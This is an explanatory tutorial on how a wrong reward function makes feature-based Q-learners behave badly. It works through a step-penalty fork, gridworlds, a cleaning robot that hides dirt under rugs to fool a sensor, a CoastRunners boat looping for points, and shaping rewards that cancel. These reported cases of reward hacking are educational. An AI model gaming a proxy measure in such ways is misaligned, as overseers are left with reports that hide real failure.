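# How a wrong reward function makes a well-fitted, feature-based Q-learner behave badly

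## Rewards, Q-values and features

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, without being shown the right action. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and it gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward. Q-learning is one of the basic methods. A Q-learner estimates how much reward each available action will bring in the long run and takes the action with the highest estimate.

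A Q-learner can behave badly even when its estimates are accurate. The designer may have written a reward function that rewards something other than what they wanted. Or the program's features, the short list of measurements it uses to describe its surroundings, may leave out something that matters. These two faults can lead to similar behaviour, and telling them apart requires a few formal concepts.

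### States, actions and returns

A learner's situation is usually described as a Markov decision process. Klein and Abbeel's *Reinforcement Learning II*, a set of slides for the introductory AI course at the University of California, Berkeley, lists its parts: a set of states, a set of actions for each state, a model T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) that assigns a number to each such step. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state are assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on how the learner got there.

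The running example is Pac-Man, the arcade game in which the player steers a character round a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. A state is the position of everything on the board. The actions are the directions Pac-Man can move. The reward might be a few points for a dot and a large loss when a ghost catches him.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. A program that knew T and R could compute the best policy without taking any actions. A Q-learner starts out knowing neither, so it has to learn by acting.

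"Best" here means the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 0, 0 and 10 give a return of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with weaker discounting. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a slight incentive to finish sooner. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends, if γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded.

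The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose a state has two actions, Left and Right. Left gives a reward of 5 and ends the task. Right gives 0 and leads to a second state, where the only action gives 10 and ends the task. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the Q-value of Left is 5 and that of Right is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so Right is better. With γ = 0.4, the Q-value of Right is only 4, so Left is better. The rewards are the same in both cases, so the designer's choice of discount factor helps determine which behaviour is optimal, even if they don't intend it to.

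Once the Q-values are known, the greedy policy simply takes the action with the highest Q-value in the current state. Russell and Song point out in *Reinforcement Learning II*, a later version of the Berkeley lecture, that this is why it helps to estimate the values of actions and not just of states. A program with only state values also needs a model of where each action leads before it can choose.

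### Learning Q-values from experience

The Left and Right calculation used a general fact, the Bellman equation. The Q-value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the Q-value of the best action in the next state. Q-learning turns this equation into a correction. The learner takes action a in state s, receives reward r, lands in state s′, and adjusts its old estimate:

error = [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)] − Q(s, a)

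Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · error

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The part in square brackets is the target, a new estimate that includes one observed reward. The learning rate α, a small positive number, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target.

Suppose that in the example above every estimate starts at 0, α = 0.5, γ = 0.9, and the agent always goes Right. On the first trip the estimate for Right stays at 0, because the reward is 0 and the second state's estimate is still 0. The second state's estimate then rises to 5 when the agent receives the reward of 10. The reward's effect moves back one state per trip, so it reaches the estimate for Right on the second trip. The target is then 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the estimate moves halfway there, to 2.25. It reaches 4.5 after the third trip and about 6.2 after the fourth, and it keeps rising towards 9.

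Klein and Abbeel note that Q-learning with a separate table entry for every state and action converges to the optimal policy, even if the learner acts suboptimally while it learns. For this to happen, the learner has to explore enough, usually by taking a random action now and then, and the learning rate has to shrink eventually, but not too quickly. The resulting policy is optimal for the reward in the formula, wherever that reward came from.

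### From a table to features

A table of Q-values quickly becomes too large to store. A small maze with 30 dots has 2³⁰, or about a billion, patterns of eaten and uneaten dots, and the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts multiply that number. A table also doesn't generalize from one state to similar ones. If a ghost traps Pac-Man in one corner of the maze, the learner learns nothing about being trapped in the other three.

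The remedy is to describe each state and action by a handful of features, which are numbers computed from them. Klein and Abbeel suggest the distance to the closest ghost, the number of ghosts, one over the squared distance to the nearest dot, and whether Pac-Man is in a tunnel. A linear Q-function then estimates the Q-value as a weighted sum:

Q(s, a) = w₁·f₁(s, a) + w₂·f₂(s, a) + … + wₙ·fₙ(s, a)

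The learner no longer stores Q-values. It stores the weights, and the correction goes to them:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α · error · fᵢ(s, a)

Each weight changes by learning rate × error × feature value. For a given error, the correction grows with the feature's value and is zero when that value is 0. Klein and Abbeel say that after an unexpectedly bad result, the learner should "blame the features that were on".

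The rule comes from ordinary least-squares regression, which finds the best-fitting line through a set of points. Write y for the target and take half the squared error, ½(y − Σ wᵢfᵢ)². Its slope with respect to the weight wᵢ is −(y − Σ wᵢfᵢ)·fᵢ, so a small step downhill adds α × error × fᵢ to that weight. Unlike the fixed targets in ordinary regression, the target here includes γ · max Q(s′, a′), which the learner computes from its own weights, so every correction can shift the targets too. The slope is nevertheless calculated as if y were fixed. This does no lasting harm with a table, but with approximation Q-learning may diverge, as Murphy warns, meaning that the estimates fail to settle.

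### One update in Pac-Man

The Berkeley slides include a worked update, which other lecturers have borrowed. The learner begins with

Q(s, a) = 4.0 · (dot feature) − 1.0 · (ghost feature)

and Pac-Man is about to move north. In the version that Weld (2016), in *Approximate Q-Learning*, taught at the University of Washington, the dot feature is one over the distance to the nearest food after the move. Its value for north is 0.5, so the nearest dot would be two squares off. The ghost feature is 1.0. The estimate for north is therefore 4.0 × 0.5 − 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.

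Pac-Man moves north and a ghost catches him. The reward is −500 and the value of the next state is 0. The error is (−500 + 0) − 1 = −501. Weld's learning rate is 0.004, so each weight changes by 0.004 × (−501) × its feature value.

| Feature | Value | Old weight | Change | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot | 0.5 | 4.0 | −1.002 | 2.998 |
| Ghost | 1.0 | −1.0 | −2.004 | −3.004 |

To one decimal place, the new function is 3.0 · (dot feature) − 3.0 · (ghost feature). Online course notes, also titled *Approximate Q-Learning*, work through the same collision but get weights of 1.5 and −6.0, only because they use a learning rate of 0.01.

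One collision has changed the estimates everywhere on the board. Suppose that in a distant corridor Pac-Man can go east, where the dot and ghost features are both 1.0, or west, where the dot feature is 0.25 and there is no ghost. Before the update, east scored 4.0 − 1.0 = 3.0 and west scored 1.0, so the greedy policy chose east. After the update, east scores about 0 and west about 0.75, so the greedy policy chooses west. Features are meant to generalize from one state to others in this way, but they do it rather crudely. A move towards food with no ghost nearby has also lost a quarter of its value, because a dot happened to be close when the ghost struck.

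A single collision reversed the ranking of east and west, although the estimate for the fatal move is still far from its target of −500. That estimate fell only from 1 to 2.998 × 0.5 − 3.004 × 1.0, or about −1.5. Each repeat of the same collision would remove 0.5% of the remaining error (0.004 × (0.5² + 1.0²) = 0.005), so halving the error would take nearly 140 repeats.

The example needs a ghost feature that increases as the closest ghost gets nearer, which is how the course notes describe it. Weld's slide instead defines the feature as the distance to the closest ghost. Under that definition, a negative weight would make the learner prefer to be near ghosts, and this update would strengthen that preference. The arithmetic is the same under either definition.

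### True reward and proxy reward

In every formula so far, r is the number the learner receives in training. It comes from the proxy reward, the reward function somebody wrote down or built. The true reward is the function that would score behaviour the way the designer wants. Usually nobody has it in a form a program could compute.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) writes R* for the true reward and R̂ for the proxy, which either designers write by hand or a program infers from human feedback that can be noisy or inconsistent. The paper calls the difference R̂(s, a) − R*(s, a) the reward gap, and measures how far a policy has gone wrong by averaging the size of this gap over the states and actions the policy visits. A flaw in the proxy therefore doesn't affect the measure if the policy never visits the states and actions where the flaw occurs.

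The gap between the proxy reward and the true reward can be large without causing bad behaviour. If the proxy were exactly twice the true reward, the gap would be large wherever the true reward was large, but every policy would keep its rank and the learner would behave as the designer hoped. A Q-learner goes wrong when the difference between the rewards changes which behaviour scores best. Reward misspecification in this narrower sense typically leads to reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores high on the proxy reward and low on the true one.

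The same substitution occurs when language models are trained. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) aims to maximise expected true reward, but updates the policy with a proxy because the true reward is not accessible.

### Two senses of "well-fitted"

People call a Q-function well-fitted in two senses. The fit may be accurate, meaning that its estimates are close to the proxy reward's true Q-values in every state. Or it may be only the best available, meaning that the weights give the lowest average error the chosen features allow, though the error in some states can still be large.

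For example, suppose that an action's Q-values in three states are 1, 4 and 9, and that the only feature has the values 1, 2 and 3 there. The estimate has to be a single weight times the feature, and no weight gives 1, 4 and 9. The least-squares weight is 36/14, about 2.57, which gives estimates of 2.6, 5.1 and 7.7. If the learner meets the three states equally often, this weight has the smallest average squared error, so more training will not help. Adding a second feature, equal to the square of the first, would allow an exact fit.

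The greedy policy chooses well when the estimates rank the actions correctly, which neither kind of fit quite measures. If two actions are worth 10 and 9, estimates of 100 and 50 are far off but lead to the right choice, while estimates of 9.4 and 9.6 are off by only 0.6 each and lead to the wrong one. Klein and Abbeel make the same point about their students' Pac-Man programs, whose value functions were probably "horrible estimates of future rewards" but still produced good decisions. So a poor fit does not prove that the policy is poor. An accurate fit is stronger evidence, because if every estimate is close to the correct Q-value, the greedy policy can confuse only actions whose values are nearly equal.

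The update error is the proxy reward received plus the discounted next estimate, minus the old estimate. The squared error that Weld minimises in his following lecture uses the same three quantities, none of which includes the true reward.

Suppose the programmer of the Pac-Man learner drops a minus sign, so that colliding with a ghost gives a reward of +500. The error is then 500 − 1 = 499. The dot weight rises to 4.998 and the ghost weight goes from −1.0 to 0.996, so the learner starts to treat nearby ghosts as good. Each further collision shrinks the error by half a per cent, just as it does with the correct reward. The two runs look equally healthy if you watch only the training error, but one is producing a Pac-Man that seeks out fatal collisions. No amount of extra data from the game would expose the mistake, because every new collision also gives +500. To find it, somebody has to read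 the reward function or watch Pac-Man play, and either way they are comparing the proxy with their own idea of good play.

### Where a policy can go wrong

A Q-learner's policy can be poor because of the reward, the features or the learning process.

The reward function may give more reward to behaviour the designer considers worse, as with the missing minus sign. A better fit then makes the learner better at producing that behaviour.

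The features may be too coarse for the task. In the extreme case, two states that need different actions have identical feature values (state aliasing). *Reinforcement Learning with Features*, a section of an AI textbook, leaves the designer to find features "adequate to represent the Q-function" and notes that this is often difficult.

The learning process may also fail to find good weights, or not have found them yet, even when the reward is correct and the features are adequate. In the two-action example, a learner that stopped after three trips Right would estimate the value of that action at 4.5, when it is actually 9. If it had already learned that Left gives a reward of 5, it would go Left.

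## A wrong reward learned correctly: a step penalty and a cleaning robot

A fault in the reward function is easiest to see in a task small enough for the features to represent every Q-value exactly, because bad behaviour then can't come from a poor fit.

### A fork with two exits

An agent starts at a fork between two one-way branches, so its only choice is which one to take. The left branch leads to an exit with a reward of −10 in one move, and the right branch leads to an exit with a reward of +10 in four moves. Every move, including the last, also adds c to the total reward, where c is a negative number meant to stop the agent from dawdling. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

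Three features describe each action. The first is the number of moves to the exit, counting the one the agent is about to make. The second is 1 if the branch ends at the good exit and 0 otherwise, and the third does the same for the bad exit. Give them the weights c, 10 and −10:

Q = c · (moves to the exit) + 10 · (good exit) − 10 · (bad exit)

At the fork this gives

Q(Left) = c − 10

Q(Right) = 4c + 10

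You can check that these are the true Q-values by adding up the rewards along each branch. The three later states on the right branch have one action each, worth 3c + 10, 2c + 10 and c + 10, and the formula gives those values too. So the fit is exact for all five state-action pairs, whatever c is.

Suppose that each move is really worth −1 to the designer, so the true reward has c = −1. Left is then worth −11 and Right is worth 4 × (−1) + 10 = 6, so a learner trained on this reward goes right.

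Suppose the designer wants the agent to finish faster and changes the step reward to −7. Left is then worth −17 and Right is worth −28 + 10 = −18, so the greedy policy goes left, into the bad exit.

As with the missing minus sign, the training error does not reveal the problem. If the agent goes left, it receives −7 − 10 = −17 and the task ends, so the target is −17. The estimate is also −17, so the error is 0. If the agent goes right, it receives −7 and reaches a state worth −21 + 10 = −11, so the target is −18, which also matches the estimate. More training would not change any of the three weights.

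The features did not cause the bad behavior either. If the designer corrects the reward to −1, the same three features fit the new Q-values exactly. Only one weight changes, from −7 to −1, and the agent goes right.

The switch happens where the two Q-values are equal:

c − 10 = 4c + 10

c = −20/3 ≈ −6.67

The good exit's reward is 20 higher than the bad exit's, but reaching it takes three extra moves. If the penalties for those moves total more than 20, the bad exit gives the higher total reward. The table shows the behaviour that results from several penalties, scored with the true penalty of −1.

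| c in training | Q(Left) | Q(Right) | Greedy choice | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −11 | 6 | Right | 6 |
| −6 | −16 | −14 | Right | 6 |
| −7 | −17 | −18 | Left | −11 |
| −10 | −20 | −30 | Left | −11 |

A step penalty of −6 is six times too large, but it does no harm because it does not reach the threshold. Increasing the penalty to −7 lowers the true return by 17 points.

Past the threshold, a larger error in c widens the action gap, the difference between the best and second-best Q-values, from 1 at c = −7 to 10 at c = −10. A little noise in the estimates might therefore lead the agent to the right action by accident at c = −7, but is much less likely to do so at c = −10.

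A penalty on every move favours the shorter branch. Here the penalty applies four times on the right branch and once on the left. Multiplying the whole reward by seven, including the exits, would have kept the ranking, with −77 for the left branch and +42 for the right. The designer went wrong by increasing the move penalty without changing the exit rewards.

The discount factor affects the threshold as well. With γ = 0.9 it moves to about −7.09, so an agent that knew the exact Q-values would go right even at c = −7. (The three features would no longer fit exactly, because the discounted cost of a walk isn't proportional to its length.)

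### How many cherries to eat

Teachers of introductory AI courses often set exercises about this effect. One in *Review MDPs Solutions*, a set of worked answers on Markov decision processes, puts Pac-Man on a board of six squares:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | B (dot) | | |
| C | D (cherry) | E | F (cherry) |

A cherry is worth 5 points and the dot 1 point. Eating the dot ends the game. Each step adds x points, which the exercise calls the living reward, and there is no discounting.

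Pac-Man has three sensible plans. He can step straight onto the dot, which takes one step. He can go down and along to the first cherry and then up to the dot, in three steps. Or he can walk to the far end for the second cherry as well and come back, in seven. The returns are:

- no cherries: x + 1
- one cherry: 3x + 6
- two cherries: 7x + 11

Eating one cherry gives a higher return than eating none when 3x + 6 > x + 1, or x > −2.5. It gives a higher return than eating two when 3x + 6 > 7x + 11, or x < −1.25. So Pac-Man eats exactly one cherry when x is between −2.5 and −1.25. At x = −1 he eats both, for a return of 4. At x = −3 he goes straight for the dot, for a return of −2, because the extra steps to either cherry would lose more points than the cherry adds.

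The exercise doesn't specify how many cherries he should eat. The reward is misspecified at x = −2 if the designer wants him to eat both cherries, and at x = −1 if the designer wants a short game and doesn't care about cherries. Behaviour changes at the thresholds, but you need the true reward to know which side of them is wrong.

### Russell and Norvig's grid world

The fork and the cherries are deterministic, meaning that every move does what the agent intends. In the best-known example of this kind the agent sometimes slips, and the step reward also determines how much risk it takes. The example comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, and the grid has four columns and three rows:

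| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | | | | +1 exit |
| Row 2 | | wall | | −1 exit |
| Row 1 | start | | | |

A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If the agent hits a wall or the edge, it stays where it is. Every square except the exits gives a reward of R, which is normally −0.04.

Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, lecture notes from the University of Waterloo, works through the best policy for several ranges of R, using the textbook's thresholds. (The notes draw the grid upside down.)

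| Reward per step, R | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Make for the nearest exit, generally even if it is the −1 exit |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1 and risk slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | Prefer the long way round, away from −1 |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk of −1 at all, however long that takes |
| Above 0 | Never leave |

The no-risk policy looks odd in the square beside the −1 exit, where the agent heads away from the exit and into the wall. Eight times out of ten it stays put, but eventually it slips up or down. It can't slip into the exit, because the exit is directly behind it. When the step penalty is close to zero, waiting for a slip is better than taking a 10% chance of losing a point. If each step earns a positive reward, the agent does best by staying in the grid forever, even though the +1 exit is still there.

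An exercise at the end of the textbook chapter, *Making Complex Decisions*, asks for all the thresholds and gives a hint: the value of any fixed policy varies linearly with R. That is also how the fork works. Each policy has an expected number of steps and an expected exit reward, so without discounting its value is

R × (expected steps) + (expected exit reward)

Each policy's value is a straight line when plotted against R, and the best policy at any given R is the one whose line is highest. The thresholds are the values of R at which the highest line changes.

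Take the third square of the bottom row. The agent can go up, past the −1 exit, or it can go left and all the way round the wall. Keeping the usual policy in the other squares and solving the equations with γ = 1 gives these values:

- long way round: 8.42R + 0.948
- shortcut: 4.13R + 0.756

The long way takes about 8.4 steps on average and ends in the −1 exit 2.6% of the time. The shortcut takes about 4.1 steps and ends there 12.2% of the time. At R = −0.04 the long way is worth 0.611 and the shortcut 0.591, so the agent takes the long way. The two routes are worth the same at about R = −0.045, so raising the penalty by 0.005 per step is enough to make the agent take the shortcut and accept nearly five times the risk of the bad exit.

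The Q-values show how close this choice is. Hahsler, in *MDP*, a worked solution of the grid in the programming language R, gets 0.651 for Left and 0.633 for Up in that square. (Hahsler attaches rewards to moves rather than squares, which adds 0.04 to every value and leaves the ranking alone.)

Discounting can also change which way the agent goes from this square. The textbook's companion code, aimacode's *Making Complex Decisions*, solves the grid at R = −0.04 with γ = 0.9. Its commentary describes a conservative policy that takes the long way round from this square, but the policy it prints sends the agent up. The commentary fits the undiscounted problem.

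The sources disagree about a detail when the step penalty is large. For R below −1.6284, Gao shows the agent in the square beside the −1 exit still heading for +1, because that is better on average. In the policy aimacode computes for R = −4, the agent in that square steps straight into −1. Solving the equations without discounting puts the switch between these two actions at about R = −1.65, so Gao's arrow is right only for penalties slightly milder than that. The same calculation gives about −0.453 for the threshold the textbook puts at −0.4278. Neither correction changes the overall pattern, but anyone who works the exercise by hand will run into them.

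A badly wrong step penalty does a lot of damage. If the true reward is −0.04 per step, the best policy has an expected return of 0.705 from the start. Under the same true reward, the policy that aimacode computes for R = −4 has an expected return of about −0.98 from the start, because the agent usually walks along the bottom row and up into the −1 exit, which would be correct if the reward really were −4 per step.

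None of these grid policies uses features. The programs store one value per square or per action and are given the rewards and probabilities in advance, so they don't need to generalize or explore. The policies are what a perfect Q-learner would learn from the same reward.

### A robot that can cover the dirt

In the fork and the grid, the designer picked a bad number. A reward can also go wrong because it measures the wrong thing. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a small task with this second flaw and trained a Q-learner on it. "Specification gaming" is another name for reward hacking.

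The task takes place in a 5 × 5 room with four dirty squares and a bin. A robot can move in four directions, vacuum, or cover dirt with a rug. Vacuuming picks up the dirt on the robot's square, and the robot can carry one unit at a time. If it vacuums on the bin's square while carrying dirt, it drops the dirt into the bin. An episode lasts 40 steps.

The designer wants dirt in the bin, so the true reward is 1 for each delivery. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the squares that don't look dirty, including any square with a rug on it. At the start the sensor counts 20 squares (25 minus four dirty ones and the bin), and it can count at most 24.

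The sensor count goes up by 1 when the robot covers some dirt or vacuums some up. It doesn't change when the robot drops the dirt in the bin, which is the only event the designer cares about. A trip to the bin helps raise the count only by letting the robot pick up something else afterward.

Before training anything, Osei wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. One covers whatever dirt it finds, and the other always delivers.

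| Hand-written policy | Final sensor count | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Covers dirt | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Delivers dirt | 23.9 | 3.6 |

The sensor barely separates them. The small difference is in favour of covering, because the honest policy sometimes runs out of time.

A Q-learner with a discount factor below 1 has another reason to cover dirt rather than vacuum it. Osei uses γ = 0.95 and trains on changes in the count, so the robot receives a reward of 1 as soon as a square starts to look clean. Suppose the robot is standing on dirt, there is more dirt two moves away, and the bin is three moves from both patches. If it covers the first patch, walks over and covers the second, its return is 1 + 0.95³ = 1.86. If it vacuums the first patch, visits the bin and then vacuums the second, the second reward comes five steps later and the return is 1 + 0.95⁸ = 1.66, so it has a modest preference for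 covering.

### What the trained robot did

Osei's learner is a deep Q-network, which replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network that outputs a Q-value for each action. Its input is a list of 126 numbers. A hundred of them describe the room's 25 squares. Each square has four numbers, one each for empty floor, dirt, covered dirt and the bin, and the one that matches the square is 1 while the others are 0. Another 25 numbers mark the robot's position, and the last indicates whether it is carrying dirt.

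So the network's input is different for every arrangement of the room. It distinguishes dirt under a rug from a clean floor, which the sensor can't do. The only relevant information missing from the input is the number of steps left. The input is the same whether 35 steps remain or two, though the time left can affect whether a trip is worth starting.

Osei trained the network for 500 episodes on the sensor reward plus a small bonus for moving towards the next target. In theory, a bonus of this form leaves the best policy unchanged. Deliveries stayed near zero throughout training. When Osei then ran the greedy policy without random exploration, the sensor counted 23 clean-looking squares, but the robot had used the cover action twice and delivered nothing.

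The input contained enough information for the robot to clean properly, so this case looks like the fork. But the evidence that the network had learned its reward correctly is weaker here. Osei doesn't compare the network's estimated Q-values with the returns the robot actually got. And 23 is one short of the maximum, which the hand-written covering policy reached on every layout, so the network probably hadn't found the best policy even for the sensor-based reward.

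It is also unclear how far the reward's preference for covering dirt explains the result. A robot exploring at random will soon cover some dirt by standing on it. To discover delivery, it has to find dirt, vacuum, cross the room and vacuum again on the bin, and the sensor gives no extra reward for finishing. Osei makes this point about exploration when explaining the design of a second agent. Because the two strategies bring nearly the same sensor reward, a learner may well settle on whichever it finds first. The sensor reward is still at fault, since it gives the learner hardly any reason to keep exploring. But a slightly different faulty reward, with the same near-tie and an easier route to the bin, might have produced a robot that mostly delivered dirt instead of covering it.

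### Adding a penalty for cheating

The second agent gets the same sensor reward with a penalty. Osei defines a cost of 1 each time the robot covers dirt, and a further cost of 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Training subtracts twice the cost from the reward. Each unit of dirt can then meet one of four fates:

| Fate of the dirt | Sensor | Deliveries | Cost | Sensor − 2 × cost |
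|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Under a rug | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| In the robot at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Still on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Covering dirt is now worse than leaving it alone, and delivering it is the only way to come out ahead.

The final greedy policy never covered anything. It delivered two of the four units, and the sensor again counted 23.

| Trained agent | Final sensor count | Deliveries | Cover actions |
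|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reward only | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| With penalty | 23 | 2 | 0 |

If you could see only the sensor count, you couldn't tell these two robots apart.

I would be easy to credit the penalty with the whole improvement, but the second agent had other help.

It trained for 800 episodes instead of 500. Osei also gave it 20 episodes of genuine cleaning to learn from, and half of every training batch came from them. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote these demonstrations in the program's memory, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards the level of the first agent. That suggests the demonstrations accounted for much of the improvement, perhaps by showing the learner a route it would rarely have found by itself. Osei doesn't report a run with the penalty but no demonstrations, or one with the demonstrations but no penalty, which would help to settle this.

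The columns of the first penalty table also contain the paper's main theoretical result. In every row, the sensor's credit equals deliveries plus cost. Adding up all the dirt in the room gives an exact identity for any policy and any episode:

sensor gain = deliveries + cost

Osei's proof lists only the first three fates, but dirt that stays on the floor adds 0 to both sides, so leaving it out doesn't affect the proof. The identity also accounts for the results of the hand-written honest policy, which raised the count by 3.9 on average and made 3.6 deliveries. The difference of 0.3 is dirt the robot was still carrying when time ran out.

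Osei checks the identity against the two trained agents and gets 2 = 0 + 2 for the first and 3 = 2 + 1 for the second. These figures don't fit the reported sensor counts. Both agents started from the same room and finished on 23, so their gains should be equal, but they are 2 and 3. The second agent's cost of 1 is also puzzling, because the paper describes its final policy as free of abandoned dirt. Since the agent covered nothing, a cost of 1 means, by Osei's definition, that it must have ended the episode with an undelivered load. These slips don't affect the algebra, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact scores.

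A guarantee follows from the identity. If something stops the robot from ever running up a cost of more than K, for instance by blocking the cover action, then

deliveries ≥ sensor gain − K

in every episode and not just on average. With K = 0, every square the sensor credits is one whose dirt really went into the bin. The guarantee doesn't make the robot industrious, since a robot that never moves satisfies it with 0 ≥ 0. Osei proves this bound but hasn't trained an agent under a hard limit. The experiments use only the fixed penalty.

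The identity also shows how much the designer must already know. Subtracting the cost from the sensor reward once instead of twice gives exactly the number of deliveries, so the two together contain the true reward, even though Osei never gives it to the learner directly. To write the cost, the designer had to list every way to earn sensor reward without cleaning, and this room has only two. Osei warns that the identity relies on each unit of dirt having one clear outcome and may not carry over to other tasks. If the robot could also push dirt under the bin, it would earn sensor reward that the cost didn't cancel, and the penalised learner would again have an incentive not to clean.

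The experiment is also small, and it comes from a single-author preprint. Both agents trained on a single fixed layout, and the preprint reports one final run for each. The experiment demonstrates that a Q-learner with detailed information about the room can end up hiding dirt when its reward comes from a sensor that can't detect dirt under rugs. How often that would happen with other layouts or random starts is unknown.

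## Rewards for progress that pay more than finishing

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress round the course. As OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains, the researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and trained the program on it.

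The boat found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat hits them. It turned in a large circle, timing its turns to reach the targets just as they came back. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

In an older case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried to teach a learner to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. The goal was 1,000 metres from the start, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024). The learner used Sarsa, which is closely related to Q-learning but updates towards the value of the action the learner actually takes next rather than the best one. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm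 rewarded the learner for driving towards the goal but "did not punish it for driving away from it" (quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, slides about a paper of the same name). The bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

On a circle with a radius of 50 metres, half of each lap brings the bicycle about 100 metres closer to a distant goal, and the other half takes it away again. If the reward were proportional to the distance gained, with no penalty for moving away, ten laps would earn as much reward as riding all the way to the goal, and more laps would earn more.

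Designers reward progress because a reward that comes only on success is hard to learn from, as with the deliveries in Osei's cleaning task. Booth, Knox and colleagues describe how experts usually replace a sparse reward, which is nearly always zero, with a denser one that they find by trial and error. Rewards added to guide learning are called shaping rewards.

### A checkpoint worth returning to

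Suppose an agent is on a checkpoint five moves from the finish. Reaching the finish gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. To guide the agent, the designer has also added a reward of 1 for each arrival at the checkpoint. The agent can therefore get a reward of 1 in two moves by stepping off the checkpoint and back on.

The reward for the first move is undiscounted, so the reward for the fifth has a weight of γ⁴. The two plans are worth:

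finishing = 10γ⁴

looping forever = γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²)

| γ | Finishing | Looping | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.48 | Loop |
| 0.9 | 6.56 | 4.74 | Finish |
| 0.95 | 8.15 | 9.74 | Loop |
| 0.99 | 9.61 | 49.75 | Loop |

The checkpoint reward does no harm at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.95 it keeps the agent at the checkpoint forever. The agent collects the finish reward only once but can collect the checkpoint reward repeatedly by looping, so giving more weight to the distant future raises the value of looping relative to finishing. A designer who raises γ to give a distant finish more weight therefore makes the problem worse.

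A very low γ doesn't help either. Finishing has the higher return only when γ is between about 0.51 and 0.94. Below that range, the 10 points for finishing are discounted so heavily that a single point two moves away is worth more, as in the first row.

Looping a few times and then finishing can't beat the better of the two plans, looping forever or finishing right away. After each lap the agent is back at the checkpoint with the same choice and the same rewards ahead, so if looping was better the first time, it still is.

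The designer could try a smaller checkpoint reward, but finishing is worth more than looping only if that reward is below 10γ³(1 − γ²), which is 0.84 at γ = 0.95 and 0.19 at γ = 0.99. This limit approaches zero as γ approaches 1, so with any positive checkpoint reward, a learner whose γ is close enough to 1 will loop. As with the step-penalty fork, these are exact Q-values, so more training wouldn't get the agent to the finish.

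### Shaping rewards that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. The reward added for a move from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A move to a more promising state usually earns something, and a move back costs something.

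In the checkpoint example with γ = 0.95, we can replace the reward of 1 with a potential of 5 at the checkpoint and 4 at the square next to it, which is one move further from the finish. Stepping off the checkpoint then gives a reward of 0.95 × 4 − 5 = −1.2, and stepping back on gives 0.95 × 5 − 4 = 0.75. A lap is therefore worth −1.2 + 0.95 × 0.75 = −0.4875, and looping forever is worth −0.4875 / (1 − 0.95²) = −5.

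If the four squares on the way to the finish have potentials of 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the finish has a potential of 0, the shaping rewards for the five moves are 0.7, 0.65, 0.6, 0.55 and −9. With discounting, these also add up to −5. Finishing is now worth 8.15 − 5 = 3.15, and looping is worth 0 − 5 = −5. Shaping has lowered the value of both plans by 5, the potential of their starting square.

You can see why by writing out the discounted shaping rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

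[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term. Only −Φ(s₀) is left. No choice of actions can change that number, so the shaping reward can't favour one policy over another. In terms of Q-values,

shaped Q(s, a) = original Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action and the action gap don't change. Klassen adds that the identity holds for every policy, including imperfect ones. A policy within 0.1 of the best return under the shaped reward is also within 0.1 of the best return under the original.

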